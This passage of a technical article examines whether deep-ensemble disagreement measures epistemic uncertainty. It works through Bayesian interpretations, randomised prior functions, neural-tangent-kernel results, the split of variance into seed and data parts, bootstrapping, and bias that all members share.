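| 99 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The posterior narrows gradually, but the ensemble's disagreement disappears as soon as the observations determine every weight, even with only one noisy observation per weight. Real ensembles rarely agree this completely, because a neural network usually has more weights than observations and its loss has many minima. Their disagreement still comes from whatever the loss and the training procedure fail to determine, and observation noise does not directly affect it.

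Young proves that disagreement can also collapse among networks that train on many datasets at once and learn to output the best prediction for whichever dataset they receive. In Young's example, all the training inputs are at $X=0$, where the labels are coin flips, and the label at $X=1$ is a hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. More observations at $X=0$ give no information about the bit, but one observation at $X=1$ would reveal it. Every well-trained network predicts 50% at $X=1$, so the networks agree even though the label there is as uncertain as a binary label can be. In the experiments, disagreement fell by three orders of magnitude while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed flat.

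Epistemic uncertainty is defined as the part of uncertainty that more data could reduce, but whether new data reduce it depends on which inputs they cover. In the two-weight model, a million more observations at the input $(1,0)$ would leave the posterior variance of $w_2$ at 1.

### Point masses at the solutions

Several researchers have argued that ensembles are Bayesian. Bayesian prediction averages the networks' predictive distributions, weighted by the posterior. Wilson and Izmailov (2020) argue in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that a good estimate of this average does not need samples from the posterior. Two networks that compute similar functions are largely redundant, so with few networks it is better to place them in different basins, as independent training does.

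They also dispute the claim that ensembles combine models. Members of a deep ensemble share one design and fit the same data, so they converge on one function as data accumulate, just as a posterior does. In the two-weight model, the members do converge, but they can do so at a different rate from the posterior.

Wilson and Izmailov used 200 chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to build a near-exact reference predictive distribution for a small regression problem. An ensemble of 50 networks came closer to this reference than variational inference, which fitted an independent distribution to each weight around one solution. Between clusters of data, the ensemble's uncertainty resembled the reference, while the variational method was extremely overconfident. Adding networks brought the ensemble closer to the reference, but adding samples barely helped the variational method. This evidence bears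 directly on the question, but it comes from one toy problem and a weak competitor. The argument about redundancy also has a gap, because choosing points for their variety and then weighting them equally changes the intended average unless the basins should have equal weight.

Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, state the assumptions. The target is normally distributed, with the mean and variance that the network predicts. The prior on the weights is normal with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay. Each trained member is then a local peak of the posterior, and the ensemble approximates the posterior by equal point masses at these peaks. The usual formulas for the ensemble's mean and variance follow from this approximation.

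The two-weight model satisfies all of these assumptions, but the approximation still fails. The posterior has one peak, at $(0.5,\,0)$, so all the point masses coincide and the estimated epistemic variance is zero. Hoffmann and Elster call the approximation crude because it leaves out the width of the posterior around each peak. They note that this hardly affects the total uncertainty when noise dominates, but can make the epistemic part much too small.

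Their remedy replaces each point mass with a normal distribution over the last layer's weights, with a single variance $\gamma$ per member, calculated after training. In the two-weight model the best $\gamma$ is $2/3$, which gives epistemic variances of 0.67 and 0.67, against the correct 0.5 and 1. These are much better estimates than zero, but a single variance cannot describe a posterior that is narrower in one direction than in another. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) similarly adds approximations of the local posterior around each trained member.

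The approximation also assumes equal weights. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025) describes it as suited to sharp peaks of equal density, and liable to fail if several members end at the same peak or the peaks have very different posterior probabilities. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023) prove in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* that, when the loss has countably many minima, a member ends at each one with the probability that its random start lies in the region from which gradient descent leads there, so the initialisation sets the weights.

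Suppose a loss has two sharp minima, one predicting 0 and the other 1, and 80% of random starts lead to the first. A large ensemble predicts 0.2 with a variance of 0.16. If the posterior gives the first minimum only 30% of the probability, the correct mean is 0.7 and the correct variance is 0.21. Training more members would not correct the ensemble's mean or variance.

Wild and colleagues conclude that a plain ensemble is not Bayesian in any commonly accepted sense. To test whether this matters, they compared plain ensembles with two versions whose limiting behavior has been proven. One adds random noise to the training steps so that members sample a Bayesian posterior, and the other also makes the members repel one another. On eight regression datasets, the plain ensemble had the best log-likelihood on three, the noisy version on three and the repelling version on two. They argue that the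 results are similar because an ensemble has far fewer members than the loss has minima. A better theoretical limit is therefore of little use to an ensemble of five. In a toy problem with 2,000 minima and 20 members, 16 members were alone in their minimum, and all three methods put the members in almost the same places.

Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, reach the opposite conclusion by using the data to choose the prior. If any prior is allowed, one that makes the observed data as probable as possible puts all its probability on weights that maximise the likelihood. These weights all explain the data equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged and the posterior equals the prior. If every ensemble member maximises the likelihood, the ensemble is an exact posterior for one of these priors.

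The proof is correct and doesn't conflict with Wild and colleagues, who hold the prior fixed. But it is compatible with almost any amount of disagreement between the networks. In the two-weight model, the likelihood is highest wherever $w_1=1$, regardless of $w_2$. Every distribution for $w_2$ therefore gives an equally good prior, whether its variance is 0 or 100, and Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues have no criterion for choosing among them. They acknowledge that such priors are arguably too strong, because they make Bayesian inference trivial. Their result makes the ensemble Bayesian, but it doesn't show that the ensemble's variance measures how uncertain we should be.

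### Noisy targets and random pulls

Small changes to training can make the two-weight ensemble exact. Osband and colleagues prove that in a linear model with normal noise and a normal prior, each member becomes an exact posterior sample if it

1. adds fresh random noise to every target, with the same variance as the observation noise, and
2. draws its own random weights $\tilde w$ from the prior and has its weight decay pull towards $\tilde w$ instead of towards zero.

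In the two-weight model, a member draws a noisy target $\tilde y$ with mean 1 and variance 1, and minimises

$$(\tilde y-w_1)^2+(w_1-\tilde w_1)^2+(w_2-\tilde w_2)^2.$$

The solution is $w_1=(\tilde y+\tilde w_1)/2$ and $w_2=\tilde w_2$. A member with $\tilde y=1.6$ and $\tilde w=(-0.4,\,0.9)$ ends at $(0.6,\,0.9)$. Over many members, $w_1$ has mean $(1+0)/2=0.5$ and variance $(1+1)/4=0.5$, and $w_2$ has mean 0 and variance 1, the same as under the posterior.

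Both changes are necessary, as the variances at the two inputs show:

| Training procedure | At $(1,0)$ | At $(0,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Random starts, no weight decay | 0 | 1 |
| Weight decay towards zero | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy target, weight decay towards zero | 0.25 | 0 |
| Original target, pull towards a random draw | 0.25 | 1 |
| Noisy target, pull towards a random draw | 0.5 | 1 |
| Exact posterior | 0.5 | 1 |

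The general proof takes a few lines. Let $X$ be the matrix of inputs, $\sigma^2$ the noise variance and $s^2$ the prior variance. The exact posterior covariance is $A^{-1}$, where $A=X^\top X/\sigma^2+I/s^2$. With the penalty weighted by $\sigma^2/s^2$, a member's solution is

$$w=A^{-1}\left(\frac{X^\top\tilde y}{\sigma^2}+\frac{\tilde w}{s^2}\right).$$

Inside the brackets, the noisy targets contribute a covariance of $X^\top X/\sigma^2$ and the random draw contributes $I/s^2$. These sum to $A$, so the covariance of $w$ is $A^{-1}AA^{-1}=A^{-1}$ for any number of observations. With $n$ observations at $(1,0)$, the variance there is $1/(1+n)$, which matches the exact posterior.

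### Randomised prior functions

Pulling a member's weights towards a random draw is often called anchoring. Osband and colleagues also give an equivalent form that acts on functions, and they prefer it for neural networks. Each member is the sum of a trainable network and a second, randomly initialised network that never changes, its *prior function*. To build an ensemble:

1. Initialise a trainable network $f_k$ at random.
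2. Make a noisy copy of the dataset, by adding noise to the targets or by resampling the examples.
3. Draw a prior function $p_k$ and freeze its weights.
4. Train $f_k$ so that the sum $f_k+p_k$ fits the noisy copy. In the exact linear version, weight decay pulls $f_k$ towards zero.
5. Predict with $f_k+p_k$, and repeat for the other members.

With the same draws as before, the prior function in the two-weight model has weights $(-0.4,\,0.9)$ and predicts $-0.4$ at $(1,0)$. The trainable part would have to add 2.0 to reach the noisy target of 1.6. Weight decay halves that to 1.0 and keeps the trainable part's second weight at zero, so the sum of the two parts again has weights $(0.6,\,0.9)$.

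Where there are data, the trainable network largely cancels the differences between prior functions. Elsewhere, training doesn't force it to, so the members' predictions still differ. Ordinary ensembles don't guarantee these differences. Osband and colleagues consider an agent that has never received a reward. Its ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in places the agent has never visited, which leaves the agent no reason to explore. If each member has a different prior function, the predictions for unvisited places still vary.

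In the experiments with such agents, prior functions did considerably better than regularizing the weights. One likely reason is that a network has an enormous number of weights but usually a small output, so a prior is easier to express on the output. Initial weights also affect how well a network trains, and putting the prior in a separate frozen network means they can be chosen for that purpose.

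For networks that are not linear in their weights, the samples are no longer exact. The user must also supply a noise level and a scale for the prior functions. In the two-weight model, the prior's scale determines the variance at $(0,1)$, just as $\alpha$ does for a plain ensemble. But the user chooses the prior's scale to express a belief, and can defend it or change it without disturbing the training.

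### Infinitely wide networks

When its hidden layers are very wide and its weights are suitably scaled, a neural network behaves like a model that is linear in its weights, because each weight needs to move only a tiny distance during training. Its training depends on the *neural tangent kernel* $\Theta(x,x')$, which measures how far a small training step on $x'$ moves the prediction at $x$.

He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, use this theory to examine plain ensembles trained on squared error. Let $f_0$ be a member's function before training. If there is a single training point $(x_1,y_1)$, the trained function is

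$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)+r\,(y_1-f_0(x_1)),\qquad r=\frac{\Theta(x,x_1)}{\Theta(x_1,x_1)}.$$

Training corrects the initial function at $x_1$ and spreads a share $r$ of the correction to $x$. The only random part is $f_0$, which in a wide network is a Gaussian process with a different covariance function, $K$. The disagreement of a large ensemble is therefore

$$K(x,x)-2r\,K(x,x_1)+r^2K(x_1,x_1).$$

In a Gaussian process posterior, the same covariance function describes the prior and determines how corrections spread. In a trained wide ensemble, $K$ describes the starting functions and $\Theta$ determines how corrections spread. He et al. explain that the ensemble therefore cannot be interpreted as a posterior unless one kernel is a multiple of the other. In the two-weight model the kernels are equal, which is why the ensemble matched the posterior for a noise-free observation.

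The size of the mismatch is easy to calculate for a network with one wide ReLU layer and no biases, in the usual scaling. The table gives the variance at a test input 60 or 90 degrees from a single noise-free training point, with all inputs of length 1.

| Angle | Plain ensemble | Posterior with prior covariance $K$ | Posterior with prior covariance $\Theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.65 | 0.63 | 1.56 |
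| 90° | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.95 |

The ensemble's variance is within about 3% of the posterior variance under the prior with covariance $K$, but the ensemble is not an exact posterior for either prior. Training only the last layer of each network would give the $K$ posterior exactly. The ensemble's variance is 42% of the $\Theta$ posterior's at 60 degrees and 47% at 90 degrees, so no constant factor would make the two match.

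He et al. prove that the plain ensemble's variance is always at least that of the $K$ posterior and at most that of the $\Theta$ posterior. They correct the ensemble by adding the variance that its starting functions lack. For each member, they draw a second random set of weights, set its last layer to zero, and calculate how fast the network's output changes when its initial weights move in that direction. They add the resulting random function, which has covariance $\Theta-K$, to the member's output and never train it. The starting functions then have covariance $\Theta$, and in the infinite-width limit each trained member is an exact sample from the $\Theta$ posterior. To allow for observation noise, they add noise to the targets and pull each member towards its own initial weights, as Osband et al. do. Adding a frozen random network as a prior function would not fix the mismatch by itself,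 because that network also has covariance $K$.

They tested the correction on 20 points in two clusters, drawn from $y=x\sin x$ with a little noise, using networks with two hidden layers of 512 units. Only the corrected ensemble reproduced the variance of the $\Theta$ posterior. The plain ensemble and the one with random pulls were more confident, and away from the data they were overconfident about the true function. They then trained on the first 700,000 records of a 2008 dataset of flight delays and tested on later flights. The corrected ensembles had a slightly worse log-likelihood when the test flights resembled the training flights, but deteriorated less as conditions changed.

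These results do not make the $\Theta$ posterior correct. He et al. say that more caution is not always beneficial, because real models are always misspecified. The theory also assumes that the kernel stays fixed during training, whereas networks of ordinary width learn new features. Even without feature learning, finite networks can deviate from the limit. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) fitted ensembles with 200 fixed random ReLU features to six points, and their variance differed substantially from that of the matching Gaussian process posterior. The two variances can be reconciled if the features are normally distributed, which ReLU features are not. *Epistemic Uncertainty and Observation Noise with the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Palla and Ciosek, 2024) estimates the posterior covariance by training a few extra predictors instead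 of relying on the ensemble's spread, and demonstrates this on synthetic regression problems.

The wide-network formula for disagreement contains the training inputs but not the training targets. Random network distillation also never uses those targets. It trains one network to imitate another that has random, frozen weights, and treats the imitation error as uncertainty. In *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that in the infinite-width limit, half the squared imitation error, averaged over $K$ outputs, has exactly the same distribution as the variance of an ensemble of $K+1$ networks trained on the real task.

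An ensemble of very wide networks would therefore show the same disagreement for a smooth target as for one that oscillates between the training points, if the inputs were the same. This property is not specific to ensembles, because a Gaussian process with a fixed covariance function also has it. In networks of ordinary width, the targets affect the disagreement by changing the features, but the theory gives no reason to expect this effect to correspond to the error.

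## Variation from random seeds and variation from the training data

The members of a deep ensemble start from different random weights but train on the same observations. If someone recorded the same bus journeys in another month, with different red lights and delays, networks trained on the new records would make different predictions. The spread among members trained on the first month's records cannot include that difference.

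### Two offices, four networks

Suppose two transport offices each record a month of eight o'clock journeys, and each trains two networks from different seeds. The networks predict these journey times, in minutes:

| Training data | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First office | 30 | 34 | 32 |
| Second office | 36 | 40 | 38 |

The four predictions average 35 and have a variance of 13, which is the sum of the variance within each office, 4, and the variance between the two office averages, 9. The first office has only its own networks, so it measures a variance of 4.

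For a network $\hat f$ trained on dataset $D$ with seed $s$, the law of total variance gives the same split:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{D,s}(\hat f(x)) = \mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_s[\hat f(x)]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_s(\hat f(x))\big].$$

The first term is the data variance and the second is the seed variance. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021) call them data variability and procedural variability in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*.

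Training more members does not reveal the data variance. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, write the prediction of member $m$ as

$$\hat f_m(x) = f(x) + d + e_m,$$

where $d$ is the error due to the dataset and $e_m$ is the error due to the member's seed. Subtracting the ensemble's average leaves $e_m - \bar e$. The term $d$ is the same for every member, so it cancels, however large it is.

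Averaging $M$ members also leaves $d$ in place. As Huang and colleagues prove, the variance of the ensemble's average prediction is

$$V_{\text{data}} + \frac{V_{\text{seed}}}{M}.$$

As the ensemble grows, this variance approaches $V_{\text{data}}$, while the disagreement approaches $V_{\text{seed}}$.

### A simulation with twenty datasets

How much the missing data variance matters depends on the relative size of the two parts. Jiménez and colleagues measured them with simulated data. Their function is

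$$y = \sin\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right)+\varepsilon,$$

with inputs between 0 and 1 and a noise variance of $x^4$. To the left of $x=0.4$ there is little noise, but the sine wave completes more than seven oscillations. To the right, the curve falls smoothly and the noise variance rises to 1. The inputs follow a Beta(1.2, 0.5) distribution, which puts only about 18% of them on the left. A dataset of 100 points therefore has around 18 points from which to learn the oscillations.

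Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 datasets of each size and trained 10 networks on each, or 200 networks per size. Each network had four hidden layers of 100 units. They call the distribution of the networks' predictions a *reference distribution*. It describes repeated training and involves no prior, so it differs from a reference posterior. They compared its variance with the epistemic estimates of several methods, including an ensemble of ten networks and Monte Carlo dropout with a rate of 0.2. The table gives averages over the test inputs.

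| Method | 100 points | 500 points |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated training (reference) | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 |

The ensemble's estimate is about a sixth of the reference at 100 points and less than a third at 500. Dropout's estimate is closer to the reference at 500 points than at 100 because the reference fell by two thirds while dropout's variance hardly changed.

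Jiménez and colleagues write that every method's estimates fall below the reference, but their estimates for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo are about 50 times the reference at 100 points and 29 times at 500. They attribute such high values to a failure to learn the function, so these runs cannot serve as a reference posterior.

They also measured the error that all the networks share, which the variance of repeated training leaves out.

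### Why the gap is sixfold

Jiménez and colleagues conclude that deep ensembles capture only the seed variance, but the missing data variance cannot account for the whole gap at 100 points. If the ensemble had captured all of the seed variance, that variance would be 0.007 and the data variance would be 0.034, nearly five times as large. In their own plot of the two components, however, the seed variance is larger at almost every input. If that holds at 100 points, the seed variance is at least half of the total variance of 0.041, or about 0.02, and the ensemble captured only a third of it. The missing data variance then explains at most a factor of two, which leaves a factor of about three unexplained.

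At 500 points the same calculation leaves a factor of 1.6, which may be due to differences in training. The reference networks trained for 500 epochs, or passes through the data, at every dataset size. Jiménez and colleagues list 50, 250 and 500 epochs for the ensemble members, which seem to correspond to the datasets of 50, 100 and 500 points. If so, the members at 100 points trained for half as long as the reference networks.

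Training time does change both parts of the variance. Chiefa, Del Debbio and Kenway (2025), in *Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties*, study networks that infer how quarks and gluons share a proton's momentum. Once the network's tangent kernel has settled, they show that its output at training time $t$ is

$$f_t = U(t)\,f_0 + V(t)\,Y,$$

where $f_0$ is the output at the start, $Y$ is the training data, and $U$ and $V$ are matrices that depend on the kernel. The simplest case is one weight and one observation $y$ at $x=1$, for which gradient descent gives

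$$w_t = e^{-t}w_0 + (1-e^{-t})\,y.$$

If the starting weight and the noise both have variance 1, the seed variance is 0.37 and the data variance is 0.15 at $t=0.5$. At $t=2$, they are 0.02 and 0.75. Which variance is larger therefore depends on when training stops, even for the same model and data.

In this simple model, shorter training increases the seed variance, which would make the ensemble's estimate too large. The opposite could happen in a deep network if the seeds matter most late in training, when networks begin to fit the oscillations and noise in different ways. Jiménez and colleagues did not test this. The ensemble's estimate at 100 points is also imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.011 around a mean of 0.007. Their simulation is good evidence that ensembles can greatly understate the variance of repeated training, but the sixfold gap is not a reliable estimate of the data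 variance.

### A million taxi journeys

With real data, nobody can draw new datasets from the source, but a large enough dataset can be divided into smaller ones. Jiménez and colleagues split 1,206,737 training records of New York taxi trips into 100 disjoint sets of 12,067 and trained five networks on each. The networks predicted the logarithm of the journey time from 14 features and were tested on journeys from later months.

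The reference variance was 0.0129, of which 0.0096 was seed variance and 0.0033 was data variance. An ensemble trained on 1% of the records estimated 0.0083, which is 64% of the total and 86% of the seed variance. Dropout estimated 0.0106. These variances are on the logarithmic scale, where the reference corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11% of the journey time and the ensemble's estimate to about 9%. The ensemble's underestimate was therefore modest on a large dataset.

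The reference is for a single network, but an ensemble's prediction is an average. The average of ten such networks would have a variance of $0.0033 + 0.0096/10 = 0.0043$, about half of the ensemble's estimate. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty. However, the disagreement between networks need not be a lower bound on the variance of their averaged prediction, and here it is higher than that variance.

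### The bootstrap and the Bayesian quantity

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, make a similar split and reach a much more favourable conclusion. They study classification and measure epistemic uncertainty with mutual information, which is the reduction in uncertainty about the label that would come from knowing the model's parameters. Computing it requires a posterior, so they estimate it with the bootstrap, a standard statistical method that imitates new datasets by resampling the one available. Their procedure is:

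1. Give every training example a random positive weight, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution.
2. Fit the model by maximum likelihood to the weighted data.
3. Repeat with new weights until there are $B$ fitted models.
4. At a test input, subtract the average entropy of the models' predicted probabilities from the entropy of their average.

Jain and Bates prove that the ratio between the Bayesian mutual information and this estimate tends to 1 as the dataset grows. Both quantities shrink in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples. The proof assumes that the model family contains the true distribution and that only one setting of the parameters produces it. Jain and Bates acknowledge that both assumptions are doubtful for neural networks. The second is false for any network with hidden units that can be swapped without changing its function.

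To connect the bootstrap with ensembles, they split the estimate into a part due to resampling the data and a part due to the seeds. An ensemble trained on the original data estimates the seed part. They measured both parts on four tasks. For each task they trained $B$ networks on each of $B$ resampled datasets, and another $B$ on the original data. With $B=25$ this takes 650 networks. For ImageNet they used $B=10$, which takes 110 networks at about eight hours each.

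| Task | Training examples | Resampling part relative to seed part | Ensemble relative to seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1.28 million | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Skin lesion images | 900 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| AG News articles | 120,000 | 0.37 | 0.88 |

The ratios are slopes of lines fitted across the test inputs. The seed part was larger on every task. The ensemble's estimate was close to the seed part and ranked the test inputs in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.94. Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles work because they capture most of an estimate that is provably correct for large datasets.

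The theorem does not support that conclusion. Under its assumptions, maximum likelihood has essentially one solution for large datasets, so networks trained from different seeds would all reach it and the seed part would become negligible. The theorem therefore shows that the resampling part agrees with the Bayesian quantity. On all four tasks the seed part dominates, so the theorem's conditions do not hold, and nothing has established that the total is close to the Bayesian value. The experiments are still useful for measuring how much the seeds and the data each contribute.

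The bootstrap may also understate the data's contribution. Dirichlet weights make some examples count more than others but never remove any, and a network flexible enough to fit every example can do so whatever the weights. When Jain and Bates resampled in the usual way, which leaves some examples out, the ratio rose from 0.11 to 0.24 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.37 to 0.47 on AG News, but fell slightly on the skin images, from 0.66 to 0.61. On 5% of CIFAR-10 it was 0.21. None of these changes made the resampling part the larger one.

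### Regression on smaller datasets

Jain and Bates used four classification tasks and an entropy-based measure. The evidence from regression is more mixed. Sluijterman and colleagues fitted a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to each of their standard regression datasets, then simulated new targets using the forest as the true function. They trained 50 networks on a single set of targets and another 50 on a new set for each network. Subtracting the first group's variance from the second's gives the data variance. The table compares their results with the others.

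| Data | Task | Data variance relative to seed variance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Classification | 0.11 | Jain and Bates |
| ImageNet | Classification | 0.30 | Jain and Bates |
| Taxi journeys | Regression | 0.34 | Jiménez and colleagues |
| AG News | Classification | 0.37 | Jain and Bates |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | Regression | 0.59 | Sluijterman and colleagues |
| Boston housing | Regression | 0.61 | Sluijterman and colleagues |
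| Skin lesions | Classification | 0.66 | Jain and Bates |
| Energy | Regression | 0.84 | Sluijterman and colleagues |
| Concrete | Regression | 1.02 | Sluijterman and colleagues |

In the regression simulations, the data variance ranges from about 60% of the seed variance (Kin8nm and Boston) to about equal to it (Concrete). Sluijterman and colleagues kept the inputs fixed and changed only the targets, so their figures omit the variation from sampling different inputs. On a protein dataset, they found that the data variance exceeded the seed variance with fewer than 5,000 training points. The data variance fell more slowly than statistical theory suggests, roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ training points instead of $1/N$.

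In a much larger experiment, reported in *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators*, Yen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained about 46,000 neural operators on problems with exact answers. A neural operator is a network that takes a whole function as input and predicts another function, often to replace a slow physical simulation. They varied the training set, the initialisation and the points at which they sampled the outputs. Initialisation often accounted for the largest share of the variance in a network's overall error, but the share depended on the architecture and the sampling. Even so, they warn that ensembles over initialisations alone can underestimate uncertainty, especially for individual predictions. Ensembles that described the average error well could still be unreliable for a particular test function.

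### A bigger ensemble or more data

Jiménez and colleagues agree with Jain and Bates that the seeds usually contribute more variance than the data. Jiménez and colleagues call the estimates "fundamentally incomplete", while Jain and Bates see a justification for ensembles. Part of the difference depends on how the estimates are used. Omitting the data variance may matter little for ranking inputs by uncertainty, since Jiménez and colleagues found that the two parts were strongly correlated across inputs. It does matter for getting an interval of the right width. If the two parts are equal, the disagreement between networks gives a standard deviation for a single network that is about 30% too small.

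Jain and Bates also suggest that people who want to reduce uncertainty may gain more from a larger ensemble than from more data. Under the variance formula, this advice applies only up to a certain ensemble size. Averaging $M$ members divides the seed variance by $M$, so once $M$ exceeds the inverse of the ratio in the table, most of the remaining variance comes from the data. That threshold is about nine members for CIFAR-10, three for ImageNet and AG News, and two for the skin images. The formula is only a rough guide here because Jain and Bates's measure is not a variance.

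More data can also reduce both the variation from seeds and the variation from the training data. In the simulation by Jiménez and colleagues, the seed variance fell as the datasets grew, because the networks' starting points mattered less. A larger ensemble lowers the variance of the averaged prediction, but it adds no information about the true function, and the disagreement among its members stays about the same.

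### What bootstrapped ensembles add

One remedy is to train each ensemble member on a different resampled dataset, so that the spread includes some data variance. Physicists do something similar in the proton fits that Chiefa and colleagues analyse, where each network has its own random initialization and its own copy of the measurements, with fresh noise added according to the known experimental errors.

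In *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) studied when bootstrapping helps by comparing plain ensembles, ensembles with randomised prior functions, and ensembles with both prior functions and bootstrapping. In a linear model, ensembles with both match the posterior exactly, even when the noise varies between inputs. They prove that ensembles with prior functions alone cannot match it if some directions in the input space have a much higher signal-to-noise ratio than others. For example, with two directions whose ratios are 1.9 and 0.1, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior is at least 0.79 after 100 observations, provided the ensemble has the correct mean. With equal ratios, this lower bound is zero.

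Their image experiments fit this pattern. Bootstrapping did not improve a well-tuned ensemble of ten on ordinary CIFAR-10. After they mislabelled a quarter of the images in five of the ten classes, so that the noise differed between classes, bootstrapping clearly improved joint predictions, which cover several images at once.

The main drawback of resampling the training data is lower accuracy, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found when they tried it. *Deeply Uncertain* (2020) reports no improvement from resampling. In regression simulations by Sluijterman and colleagues, resampled ensembles often had around 20% higher prediction error than ordinary ensembles.

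Bootstrapping also failed to widen the spread in experiments by Jiménez and colleagues, who trained each member on a sample of 60% of the data. On the simulated data, the bootstrapped ensemble's variance was slightly lower than the plain ensemble's at both sizes. One reason they give is that resampling adds no new observations. If a dataset has no points on one of the oscillations, neither does any resample, and every member has to predict that region without data.

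That explanation fits the taxi data less well, because each dataset had 12,067 records. For a simple average, 60% subsamples would recover about two thirds of the data variance, which would have raised the estimate from 0.0083 to about 0.0105, but the bootstrapped ensemble's estimate was 0.0082. The data variance may be smaller than 0.0033, however, because an average over five seeds still contains a fifth of the seed variance, which counts as data variance unless the calculation corrects for it. Correcting for it would lower the data variance to about 0.001 and the expected increase to only 0.0006.

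Sluijterman and colleagues avoid the loss of accuracy by estimating the two parts separately:

1. Train an ordinary ensemble on the full dataset, saving a copy of each member after 70% of its training.
2. For each member, simulate new targets from the mean and noise variance that it predicts.
3. Return to the saved copy and repeat the last 30% of training on the new targets.
4. Use the squared differences between the original and retrained members to estimate the data variance, and the disagreement among the original members to estimate the seed variance.
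5. Calculate the variance of the ensemble's average as $V_{\text{data}} + V_{\text{seed}}/M$.

Starting from a copy saved late in training is meant to keep each network near the same solution, so that the change comes from the targets rather than the seed. The average prediction is the same as the ordinary ensemble's, but training takes 30% more computation and each prediction takes twice as many forward passes. The estimated data variance was within about 10% of the measured value on Boston, Concrete and Energy, but 60% too high on Kin8nm.

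They then built intervals meant to contain the true function 80% of the time, and checked the actual percentage at each test input over 100 simulated datasets. On the Concrete data, the typical deviation from 80% was 16 percentage points for their method, 29 for an ordinary ensemble and 57 for an ensemble trained on resampled datasets. Their method was better than the ordinary ensemble on seven of the eight datasets. But at some inputs its intervals contained the true value far too rarely, because the networks were wrong in the same direction whichever targets they trained on.

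## Errors that all the sampled networks share

Bias is error in the same direction whichever targets the networks train on. It remains after averaging over all seeds and datasets, so the spread of an ensemble's predictions would not reflect it even if each network trained on a fresh dataset.

### Why the spread cannot show a shared error

All the networks share the bias, just as they share the error due to the dataset, so both cancel out of the disagreement between the networks' predictions.

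The spread of the weights also fails to reveal an error that all the networks share. Adding 10 to the constant in the output layer of every network in the bus ensemble raises every prediction by 10 minutes but leaves the variance of each weight and the variance of the predictions unchanged. A measure computed from the spread therefore has the same value for the original and shifted ensembles, so it cannot show which one is closer to the truth. The same holds for dropout samples, provided that dropout does not mask the constant, and for exact samples from a posterior.

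Jiménez and colleagues distinguish two sources of shared error. *Approximation error* arises when no function in the model's family matches the truth, as when someone fits a straight line to $x^2$. *Estimation bias* arises when the family contains the truth but training systematically misses it because of finite data and regularisation, such as weight decay, early stopping and dropout. They consider estimation bias the more important source in deep learning, since large networks can approximate almost any function.

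Regularisation also reduces the variance, so it can make a model look more certain while making it less accurate. An example is the one-weight model with a true weight of 2 and nine observations at $x=1$, as the strength of the weight decay varies. A strength of 1 corresponds to the standard normal prior.

| Weight decay | Variance over repeated training | Squared bias | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
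| 0 | 0.111 | 0 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.040 | 0.130 |
| 9 | 0.028 | 1.000 | 1.028 |

The strongest weight decay cuts the variance to a quarter and raises the expected squared error ninefold.

### What a variance head learns

An error that all the sampled networks share can still add to the predicted uncertainty. Where there are training data, a variance head includes it in its estimate of the noise.

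For a predicted mean $\mu$ and a predicted variance $s$, the Gaussian negative log-likelihood of an observation $y$ is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{1}{2}\log s + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2s}.$$

Observations at $x$ are $y = f(x)+\varepsilon$, with noise variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $(y-\mu)^2$ is therefore $\sigma^2 + (f-\mu)^2$, because the noise has mean zero and the cross term drops out. Setting the derivative of the average loss with respect to $s$ to zero gives

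$$\frac{1}{2s} - \frac{\sigma^2+(f-\mu)^2}{2s^2} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \sigma^2 + (f-\mu)^2.$$

The variance head learns the noise variance plus the squared error of the mean. Jiménez and colleagues take this result from *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation* (2023). In that paper, Zhang, Ma and colleagues conclude that likelihood training "highly overestimates" aleatoric uncertainty and propose removing noise from the observations to estimate it better.

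Suppose the true value at some input is 1, the noise has standard deviation 0.1, and every member of an ensemble predicts 0.6. Each variance head learns the noise variance plus the squared error, $0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17$. Because the members agree, the standard split gives an aleatoric variance of 0.17 and an epistemic variance of 0, although 94% of the total comes from not knowing the function.

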